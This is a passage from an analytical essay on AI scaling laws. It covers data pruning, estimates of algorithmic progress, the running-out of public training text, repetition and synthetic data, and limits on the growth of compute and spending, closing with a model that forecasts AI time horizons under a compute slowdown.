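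That closely matches the range of 0.15 to 0.18 that other researchers have estimated from Chinchilla's runs. Liu and Gore also fitted their formula to two more families of models, but they fixed the exponents in advance for most of these fits. Those fits therefore show only that 1/3 is compatible with the data, and other values might fit too. They call their view a hypothesis that needs more verification, and they reconcile it with Cagnetta's smaller exponents by suggesting that the text sets the slope early in training and softmax sets it later. If they are right, getting a steeper curve would require changing something basic about how the networks learn, and Liu and Gore mention only preliminary evidence that this is possible.

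### Choosing which examples to train on

Developers can also train on selected examples instead of unfiltered text. In 2022 this looked like a way to avoid power-law scaling altogether. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argued that returns diminish because most new examples repeat what a model has already learned, so discarding the redundant ones should help.

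They worked out the theory for the perceptron, a very simple network that separates two classes with one flat boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels random points and a "student" tries to recover the teacher's boundary from them. With randomly chosen points, the student's error falls as 1/D. Points far from the boundary are easy and add little, while points close to it show where it runs. If the student trains only on the hardest points, and the researcher discards a larger share as the pool of points grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of points kept. (When data are scarce, it is better to keep the easy points.)

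The researchers tested the idea with image classifiers on three standard datasets: CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. The error fell faster than a power law on all three as the pruned dataset grew, over the range they tested. On ImageNet, however, most of the ten ways of scoring examples that they compared worked poorly, and even the best let them discard only about 20% of the pictures without losing accuracy.

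The exponential gain is much less useful to a developer who is short of data. If the developer always keeps the same fraction of the pool, say the hardest fifth, the error drops exponentially at first and then returns to the original power law. To stay on the exponential curve, the developer has to keep an ever smaller fraction of an ever larger pool. In the perceptron, training on a subset cannot be expected to beat training on the full pool, because the subset rules out fewer wrong boundaries. The error from training on the full pool falls only as one over its size, so the pool has to grow exponentially for the error to fall exponentially. The developer still has to collect all of these examples, even though the model trains on only some of them.

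The savings in compute are limited for the same reason. Scoring an example takes less compute than training on it, but the developer has to score the whole pool. Once the pool is large enough, scoring uses most of the compute, and the power law returns with a better prefactor.

The method for scoring examples also has to be nearly perfect. Sorscher and colleagues scored examples with a quickly trained model and measured its quality by the angle between its boundary and the teacher's. When the angle was 10 degrees, pruning a large pool to less than 24% of its size brought no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit was 46%. Once pruning reached its limit, the curve reverted to a power law.

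Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, found a more general problem with all methods that score each example and keep the top scorers, including the one Sorscher and colleagues used. Such methods usually do worse than random selection when they keep 30% of the data or less. The selected examples no longer resemble the full data, so the model learns to solve a slightly different problem. Ayed and Hayou proved that the resulting error can persist even with unlimited data. Mixing in randomly chosen examples and correcting for the imbalance reduces the damage, but they do not claim that this beats the power law.

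These proofs are consistent with the perceptron theory, because the perceptron is a special case. Its labels contain no noise and the student can copy the teacher exactly, so the right answer for the full data is also right for any subset. In text, by contrast, a token may be hard to predict because it carries rare information, or because it is a typing error that no model could foresee. A score based on difficulty will tend to favour both kinds of token.

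The evidence for language models suggests that data selection gives a useful but limited gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put published estimates of the compute saving at threefold or less, and considered them too uncertain to include in their own totals. A threefold saving would improve the curve's prefactor once but leave its slope unchanged.

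### Whether past progress changed the slope

Algorithms have improved quickly for more than a decade, so their history should show whether researchers can change scaling exponents. The usual estimate of the pace comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months (restated in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026), which is equivalent to a yearly fall of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

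Estimates based on benchmark scores are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched the estimated capability of earlier ones with less training compute, and put the gain at about sixfold a year. A post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, put the gain at 16-fold to 60-fold. The estimates presumably differ in part because they count different things. Improved fine-tuning or training data that resemble the test can raise a benchmark score without improving the prediction of ordinary text.

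All these figures are based on the assumption that progress is a multiplier that grows with time and is the same for models of any size. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by removing or replacing the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time. These included its activation functions, normalisation and optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to transformers, they reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. After including other innovations from the literature, the researchers could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, whereas the 2024 study had estimated 22,000-fold for the whole period.

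Most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before 2017, and found that the transformer's curve was steeper. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The gap grew to about 77-fold when they extended the curves to 2017 compute budgets. But the curve for a transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017 had almost the same slope as the curve for a modern one.

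The other gain that grew with scale came from replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Chinchilla's. Under Kaplan's advice, data grow only as C^0.27. With Chinchilla's original constants, the part of the loss due to limited data then falls as C^(−0.076), about half as fast as the excess loss falls under the best split between model size and data. Developers who followed Kaplan's advice would therefore have wasted a larger share of their compute as they scaled up.

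Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two changes explain 88% of the progress they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They had to extrapolate a long way, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters. But if the estimate is even roughly right, progress changed the exponent in one large step, around 2017, and mostly improved prefactors afterwards.

That history shows that a new architecture can make the curve steeper, but it also weakens the hope that better algorithms will keep progress going once compute stops growing quickly. When a steeper curve replaces a shallower one, the measured gain over the old method rises every year that budgets rise, even if nobody invents anything new. Progress measured against an LSTM would then continue, even though there would be none measured against an early transformer with the same slope. Some of the yearly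 threefold gain may therefore come from growth in compute rather than from new algorithms. The LessWrong reply to Ord assumed that this gain would continue after spending levelled off, but on Gundlach's account it would shrink.

Even the prefactor gains have needed growing inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that headcount at AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT's release.

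Newer work suggests that the transformer's own slope can still improve. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) started training with a shallower network and made it deeper partway through by copying its middle layers. They also changed how signals pass between blocks of layers. They tuned each design separately, because a poorly tuned baseline would make any new method look good. A standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to match their best design at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.55 times as much at 10²⁰. To check the fitted curve, they trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters on eight times the largest budget used in the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than the curve predicted.

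The reduction in compute grows from 1.30-fold to 1.55-fold over a hundredfold increase in scale, which implies a small change in slope, with an exponent about 4% higher. With Chinchilla's original constants, halving the excess loss would then take about 77 times as much compute, instead of 91 times. Chen and colleagues project a 2.7-fold reduction at 10²⁵ FLOP, but they compared their largest model with an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer, not with a trained transformer. Their result still counts against a strict reading of Liu and Gore, who expected architectural changes within the current family to affect only the coefficients.

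Changing the optimizer might steepen the curves more. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, compared five optimizers on a simplified regression problem whose statistics resemble those of language. The exponent for model size was 0.12 with plain gradient descent and 0.31 with the most sophisticated method. Halving the error therefore takes a model about 320 times larger with the former and about 9 times larger with the latter. Ramani and Jain leave open whether language models would benefit similarly, and the existing evidence is discouraging. Gundlach and colleagues found no clear change of slope between two common optimizers. Muon, a newer optimizer, has a roughly constant advantage over AdamW, the usual choice, needing about 1.4 times less compute across the scales tested.

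### The example of human learners

People learn language from far less text than any of these models. Someone who heard or read 20,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 150 million words, or roughly 200 million tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 7,000 times as many, and developers now use more. As Cagnetta and colleagues recall, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1980 that children hear too little for examples alone to explain how they learn to speak. Language models have since learned language from examples alone, but only from more text than any child could hear.

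This shows that learning a language doesn't require trillions of tokens, and optimists take it as proof that much better learning is possible. But it is little evidence about the exponent, because a single comparison gives only one point on a curve. People could have a much better prefactor with the same exponent. They also get a great deal of help that doesn't come as text, including what they see and do, corrections from other people, and whatever evolution has built into the brain.

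In the WikiText experiments, models trained on about 100 million words could use only a few tens of tokens of context. An adult who has heard and read a similar amount of language can follow an argument across many pages. So people have some way of using long contexts that doesn't depend on first detecting faint statistical relations between distant words. A learning method that did the same from text alone would not be bound by the exponent γ/(2β) in Cagnetta's theory.

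## How far the supply of training data can stretch

The argument that growing inputs offset diminishing returns depends on data growing along with compute, roughly doubling every year if compute quadruples. But in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) put the growth of web text at only 3% a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold. At those rates, over a decade the text would grow by about a third and the compute about a millionfold.

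Ilya Sutskever said in a talk at NeurIPS in December 2024 that AI had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet. This can be true even if developers have not yet used all existing text, so the timing of any slowdown depends on how much is left.

### How much public text exists

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made a widely cited estimate of how much text is on the indexed web. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

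They then judged that developers could train on only 10% to 40% of this text without losing much performance, because the rest is repetitive or poor. They also assumed that training on the good text several times is as useful as having three to five times as much of it. These adjustments give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, including the benefit of repetition, from roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

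The largest training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, reaching around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion. If the trend continued, a single training run would use the whole effective stock in 2028, with an uncertainty range of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers who train smaller models on extra data, to make them cheaper to run, would reach that point about a year earlier.

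*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites this forecast as if it named 2026, but 2026 is only the early end of the range. If datasets of 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 grew on trend, they would reach about 60 to 90 trillion in 2026, close to the 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. On these figures, developers would have to start repeating most of their data around 2026, and further repetition would stop helping about two years later. It is hard to check whether developers have followed the trend, because the makers of leading models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra did not report the size of their datasets.

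Faster growth of the web would not change the date much. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock grows by between 0% and 10% a year. If it grew by 20% a year, it would be 2.4 times as large after ten years as it would have been at 10%. Training datasets grow by that factor in one year.

### Why fixed data sets a ceiling

Suppose a developer has U tokens of text and no way to get more. In Chinchilla's formula, the loss is then

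L(N) = (E + B/U^β) + A/N^α

Everything in the brackets is now constant. A larger model shrinks only the last term, so the loss approaches E + B/U^β but never goes below it. When data and model size grow together, each doubling of compute removes the same share of the loss above E. With data fixed, each doubling removes a smaller share than the last, and eventually even a millionfold increase in compute makes almost no difference.

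At the projected point of full use, a compute-optimal model would have 20 trillion parameters and train on 400 trillion effective tokens. The original Chinchilla constants give it an excess loss of 0.046 nats, and making the model infinitely large could remove 27% of that. The corrected constants give an excess of 0.021 nats, of which 55% could be removed. With this much text, then, unlimited compute would at best cut the excess by about half. If text were unlimited, compute that grew fourfold a year would halve the excess about every three years.

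These figures are only a rough guide, because they extend the formula to 800 times the data in the largest Chinchilla runs. A training method that lets a model learn more from each token would also lower B, and therefore the asymptote.

### What repetition buys

The cheapest way to stretch a dataset is to train on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, measured what this is worth in more than 400 training runs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. The team summarised the runs by replacing the number of tokens with an effective number

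D′ = U · [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. The team also found that mixing in program code could double the effective amount of data, even for tests of ordinary language.

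In this formula, extra passes may become useless but can never do harm. Real models overfit if they read the same text too often, which means that they memorise it and get worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added overfitting as a separate cost:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R^δ · (N/U^γ)^η

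The first three terms are Chinchilla's, and they count repeated tokens as new. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, where P sets the overall level and the exponents set how strongly the penalty depends on the number of repeats, the size of the model and the amount of unique text. With the fitted values, doubling the repeats multiplies the penalty by 3.2. Doubling the model's size multiplies it by 2.5, because larger models memorise more easily. Doubling the unique text divides it by 1.8.

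The table applies the fitted law to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens. All losses are in nats.

| Passes over the text | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

The first few repeats carry almost no penalty, the best result comes at about eight passes, and by the sixteenth pass the penalty has cancelled much of the gain. For runs with repeated data, the new law explained 99% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula.

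Under the new law, the best use of 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is to train a model with 2.2 billion parameters for three passes over the data, whereas the 2023 formula favors 950 million parameters and seven passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger reached a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller 19.3 (lower is better). They fitted the law to models of up to 1 billion parameters and 16 passes, and they do not claim that the exponents hold at the scale of commercial models.

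Stronger weight decay can reduce the penalty for repeating data. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which makes memorisation harder. Raising it to ten times the usual value cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70%. The stronger setting made models worse when they were trained on the text only once, so it helps only developers who are short of data.

### Spending compute to save text

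Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with very little text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a person encounters in twenty years. With standard methods, more passes over the text and larger models soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes for each.

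They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as models grew. Their fitted curve is

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. At 1.4 billion parameters, only 0.035 nats separate the model from the asymptote. A model a hundred times larger would remove nearly all of that, and after that nothing would be left to gain from size. The researchers estimate that with unlimited text the loss would approach about 1.9, so roughly 1.5 nats of the 3.43 are due to the shortage of data.

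The researchers next improved results with an ensemble: they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so the average is more accurate than any single model.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard training, best result | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
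| The same, with training settings chosen for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

The first figure is a measurement, and the other four are limits that fitted curves approach. Standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last figure. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single small model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

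Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The data curves for the different methods had nearly the same exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24, and nearly the same floor, so the better methods improved the prefactor but not the slope. If that holds at larger scales, the 5.17-fold saving would stay the same, but this is only an extrapolation.

If data needs double every year, a one-off saving of a factor of m delays the shortage by log₂(m) years. A 5.17-fold saving delays it by about 2.4 years, the 3.75-fold saving reached in practice by 1.9 years, and even a thousandfold saving by only ten years. If datasets instead grow 2.4-fold a year, as Villalobos and colleagues measured, the 5.17-fold saving lasts 1.9 years.

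Kim and colleagues report a larger saving on mathematical text, a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed. They continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with other researchers' settings scored 39.2%. But part of the gain came from using less text in each training step, which alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%. The run on 73 billion tokens did not use these smaller batches, so the comparison probably overstates how much text the ensemble saved.

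Baron and colleagues found a problem in the earlier advice on repeating training data. When they applied Lovelace's law to 100 million unique tokens, the best achievable loss fell until the compute budget reached about 10¹⁸ FLOP and then rose. It rose because using a larger budget on the same text requires a bigger model or more passes through the text, and both increase the overfitting penalty. Lovelace's team had tested only budgets below the point where the loss starts to rise.

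Baron and colleagues trace the problem to two choices. Lovelace's team kept weight decay constant within each set of runs, although larger models and more passes need more of it, and did not consider ensembles. Baron's team tuned the settings for 110 combinations of data, model size and number of passes, and fitted a rule for adjusting them. Under this rule, doubling the passes requires about 1.6 times the weight decay. They also added a term to Lovelace's law for the gain from averaging an ensemble of M models. This gain grows roughly as 1 − 1/M, so two models give about half of the possible gain and four give about three quarters.

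In their own set-up, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. Better settings alone only delayed the rise in loss, but with ensembles added, the loss kept falling over the whole range they tested.

Both studies were tiny by commercial standards. Llama 3's dataset was 75,000 times the size of Kim's main one and 150,000 times the size of Baron's. Both also used a lot of compute for so little text. Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for 100 million tokens, and Baron's team used up to 33,000 times that. A developer whose compute quadruples every year would have only about 27 times the compute-optimal amount for its text 2.4 years after the text stopped growing, so the 2.4-year estimate is probably too high.

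Baron's rule of thumb also suggests that ensembles would become worthwhile some years too late to prevent a slowdown. Under the rule, an ensemble of two models is worthwhile once compute exceeds 1.4 × 10⁴ · U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of tokens in the dataset. For 100 trillion tokens, that is about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a hundred times the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect public text to run out. The exact figure means little, because the rule comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens.

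### Text written by models

Language models can produce almost any quantity of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. They considered synthetic text one of the most promising ways around the data shortage, though the evidence at the time was mixed.

The main danger is known as model collapse. If developers train a model on the output of an earlier model, and repeat this over several generations, the text can become more uniform and less realistic as information about the original human writing gets lost. Keeping human text in the mix reduces the danger. (Mathematics and programming are easier cases, because software can check many of the answers.)

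How much synthetic text helps depends on its type. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared more than 1,000 models trained on web text, rephrased web text, model-written textbooks, and mixtures of these. The best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text, and rephrasing caused no degradation at the scales tested. Models trained only on generated textbooks had notably higher loss in many areas, and mixtures that included such textbooks showed patterns that theories of model collapse predict. The study covered a single round of generation, so it does not rule out damage that builds up over many rounds.

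In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) added the share of rewritten text to the scaling law and counted the compute needed to produce it. If the rewriting model is as large as the one being trained, producing each rewritten token takes about two thirds as much compute as training on it.

Their first experiments assumed plentiful human text and used rewrites by an existing small model, SmolLM2. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. They tested the forecast by training a 22-billion-parameter model at the larger budget. The table shows its loss in bits per byte of text rather than per token.

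| Test text | Human text only | 32% rewrites | SmolLM2 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| General web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Program code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The new model beat SmolLM2, the rewriter, on 10 of the 16 sources with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute, so a weaker model's text does not cap what a stronger one can learn. But a third of the average gain came from program code, which SmolLM2 had been trained on and the new model's human text mostly lacked, so the rewrites had passed on knowledge from other human data. The rewrites made no difference on general web pages.

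The second set of experiments is closer to the position of a leading developer, who has no stronger model to use. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of human text. They trained a rewriter on that text, showed it a small set of example rewrites from a stronger model, and used its output to train a new model of the same size. Models trained on human text alone overfitted after about three passes. Adding rewrites lowered the loss at every model size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as compute increased eightfold.

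A model can learn from its own rewrites of text it has already seen, even though rewriting adds almost no new facts. Training doesn't extract everything from a passage in one form, and a different wording gives the next model another chance to learn what was missed. Kim and colleagues similarly found that a new model trained on a mixture of the original tokens and text generated by an earlier model of the same size did better than the earlier model.

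Rewriting text is therefore better than repeating it verbatim, but it probably has a limit too. Roberts and colleagues cite one study of synthetic mathematics text in which gains levelled off at about 300 billion tokens, and another in which Qin and colleagues project that paraphrases will stop helping models above 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues counter that projection with their result from a 22-billion-parameter model, but that model had plenty of human text and an outside rewriter. Their experiments with a fixed stock of text used models of at most 3 billion parameters. They also found that rewrites helped less when the original text was of higher quality.

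### Private and paid-for text

Much human writing is not on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that using all of this text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. No developer is likely to get all of it, because it is split among several competing companies, and training on private messages would violate people's privacy and risk lawsuits. Much of the text is also low quality. Images and video would not close the gap either, since Villalobos and colleagues estimate that they are equivalent to 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens.

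Developers can also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That would roughly double the stock of good text, which covers one year of growth in data needs.

Paid writing makes more sense for specialised subjects, where a small amount of text has more effect. At a tenth of that typing speed, 10,000 experts could write about 7 billion words a year, more than the 4 billion tokens of mathematics in Kim's experiment. Such text could make models much better at chosen kinds of work, but it would barely affect the loss on general text that scaling curves measure.

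## How long compute and spending can keep multiplying

Growth can offset diminishing returns only if compute, as well as text, keeps multiplying. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. An earlier Epoch AI analysis recommended a figure of four to five times a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 850 times as much as Chinchilla. There is little public data on closed models since early 2025, so outsiders can't confirm that the trend held through 2026.

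### Where the growth comes from

A run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor. Chip numbers grew 1.69-fold a year, chip speed 1.41-fold and training time 1.53-fold, so more chips account for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. (The three multiply to 3.6-fold, less than the 4.2-fold trend in compute itself, because the data for some models lack one factor or another.)

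Of the sources of compute growth, longer training runs will stop contributing first. A developer whose run takes too long loses out to a rival who waits and starts with better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects leading models to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, annual growth in training compute drops from 4.2-fold to 2.7-fold. Halving the excess loss, which takes 91 times the compute under the original Chinchilla constants, would then take 4.5 years instead of 3.2.

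Chip improvement has no comparable deadline. According to Epoch's dashboard, performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, but unevenly. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Developers would therefore have to make up any shortfall by using more chips, which is the most expensive factor to increase. The dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found a slower rise of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

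### Money, electricity and memory

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for 2027, about 60% more than the 2026 plans, as reported in *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026), though the bank may be counting a slightly different group of companies.

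If each year spending grows by 60% to 84% and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, purchases of compute grow 2.4-fold to 2.7-fold. Epoch AI's direct measurement is consistent with this range. It shows that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

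World supply is thus growing much more slowly than the largest training runs. Leading developers have outpaced it partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will hold about 80% within five years, or within three if the world's grows only 2.5-fold a year. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's. Quadrupling it every year would then require total investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which is already close to 1% of world output. Josh You thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

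Chips also need buildings and power. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, it would reach about 6 million H100s by January 2028. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then, so growth will fall behind the trend unless someone opens a larger site.

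A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, costs $38 billion up front. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state. OpenAI's computing power grew about a third faster per year than the electrical capacity behind it. If the whole industry's efficiency improved at that rate while its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, its demand for power would rise 1.9-fold a year, or twelvefold in four years. AI would then need hundreds of gigawatts, while the entire United States uses a little under 500 on average. Electricity probably won't prevent next year's largest training run, but the power required makes it hard to assume that compute can keep growing at the current pace for another four years.

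The evidence on memory is less direct. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in Epoch's May 2026 breakdown, up from 52% in early 2024. The increase could reflect scarcity or just chips that carry more memory. Supply in general does look tight. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 (You), and Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late (Fitzgerald).

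### How large a run could be by 2030

Epoch's trends appear set to continue through 2030, according to its dashboard. If compute for the largest training run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, it will reach about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030. If it grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with world chip sales, it will reach about 3 × 10²⁸. Villalobos and colleagues expected a single run to use up the public text at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is between these two projections.

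An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. At that rate, reaching the lower total in nine months would take 3.3 million H100s. That is fewer than Hyperion should have in 2028, so companies would need little beyond the sites they are already building. The higher total would take about 74 million, nearly four times as many as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so world supply would have to grow rapidly for several more years.

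### When spending meets the size of the economy

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Suppose a fifth of this, $10 billion, goes to training, and world output is $110 trillion and grows by 3% a year. The table shows how long the training budget would take to reach a given share of world output.

| Yearly growth in the budget | Years to reach 1% | Years to reach 10% |
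|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (Epoch's trend in training costs) | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 3-fold (OpenAI's compute spending) | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 2.4-fold (the trend from 2016) | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| 1.7-fold (investment by the large cloud companies) | 9.4 | 14 |

The starting sum makes little difference. Using all $50 billion brings the dates in the threefold row forward by only a year and a half. If society would pay ten times more, growth could continue for only about two more years at the faster rates. No economic law caps a company's spending at 1%, but the current growth in spending has to end in the early or middle 2030s unless AI makes the economy much larger.

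Reaching the ceiling would not stop progress. If spending then rose only with the economy and chips kept improving at their present rate, training compute would still grow 1.53-fold a year. Growth would also slow gradually, because new chips add to those already installed. If spending went flat after a year in which the world's stock of compute tripled, as it did in 2025, and no chips were retired, the stock would still double the next year, then grow 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold in the two years after that.

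How much of the current pace of AI progress can continue depends mainly on algorithms. The table is based on the estimated threefold yearly gain from better algorithms and on the assumption that ability rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. The reduction in excess loss is calculated with the original Chinchilla constants.

| Situation | Growth in effective compute | Pace of progress | Yearly cut in excess loss |
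|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows fivefold | 15-fold | 100% | 34% |
| Spending grows with the economy, algorithms keep improving as before | 4.6-fold | 56% | 21% |
| Spending grows with the economy, algorithms slow down in proportion | 2.1-fold | 27% | 10% |

The last row matters because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments use chips too.

### The compute-slowdown model

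*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, written in November 2025 by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, makes that dependence explicit. Let Y be METR's 50% time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments and A the multiplier from better algorithms. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

In the first, the horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, which comes from the economics of research, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. (This β is unrelated to Chinchilla's.) When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E.

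Both time horizons and research compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. For that to happen under these equations, F has to be a power law. It follows, if training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, that

growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. A fall in compute growth from fivefold to 1.53-fold a year, as in the table above, would stretch a seven-month doubling time to about 26 months.

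The researchers then checked whether F looks like a power law. To vary compute but not algorithms, they compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured Llama's horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own intercept, a single slope on log-log axes explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, which left the largest short of data. Adjusting for this with Chinchilla's formula raised the figure to 95%. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and the researchers don't consider it decisive.

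The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later than the trend implies.

More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. If progress drops to a quarter of its old pace, a milestone that was due one year into the slowdown comes three years late, and one due two years in comes six years late.

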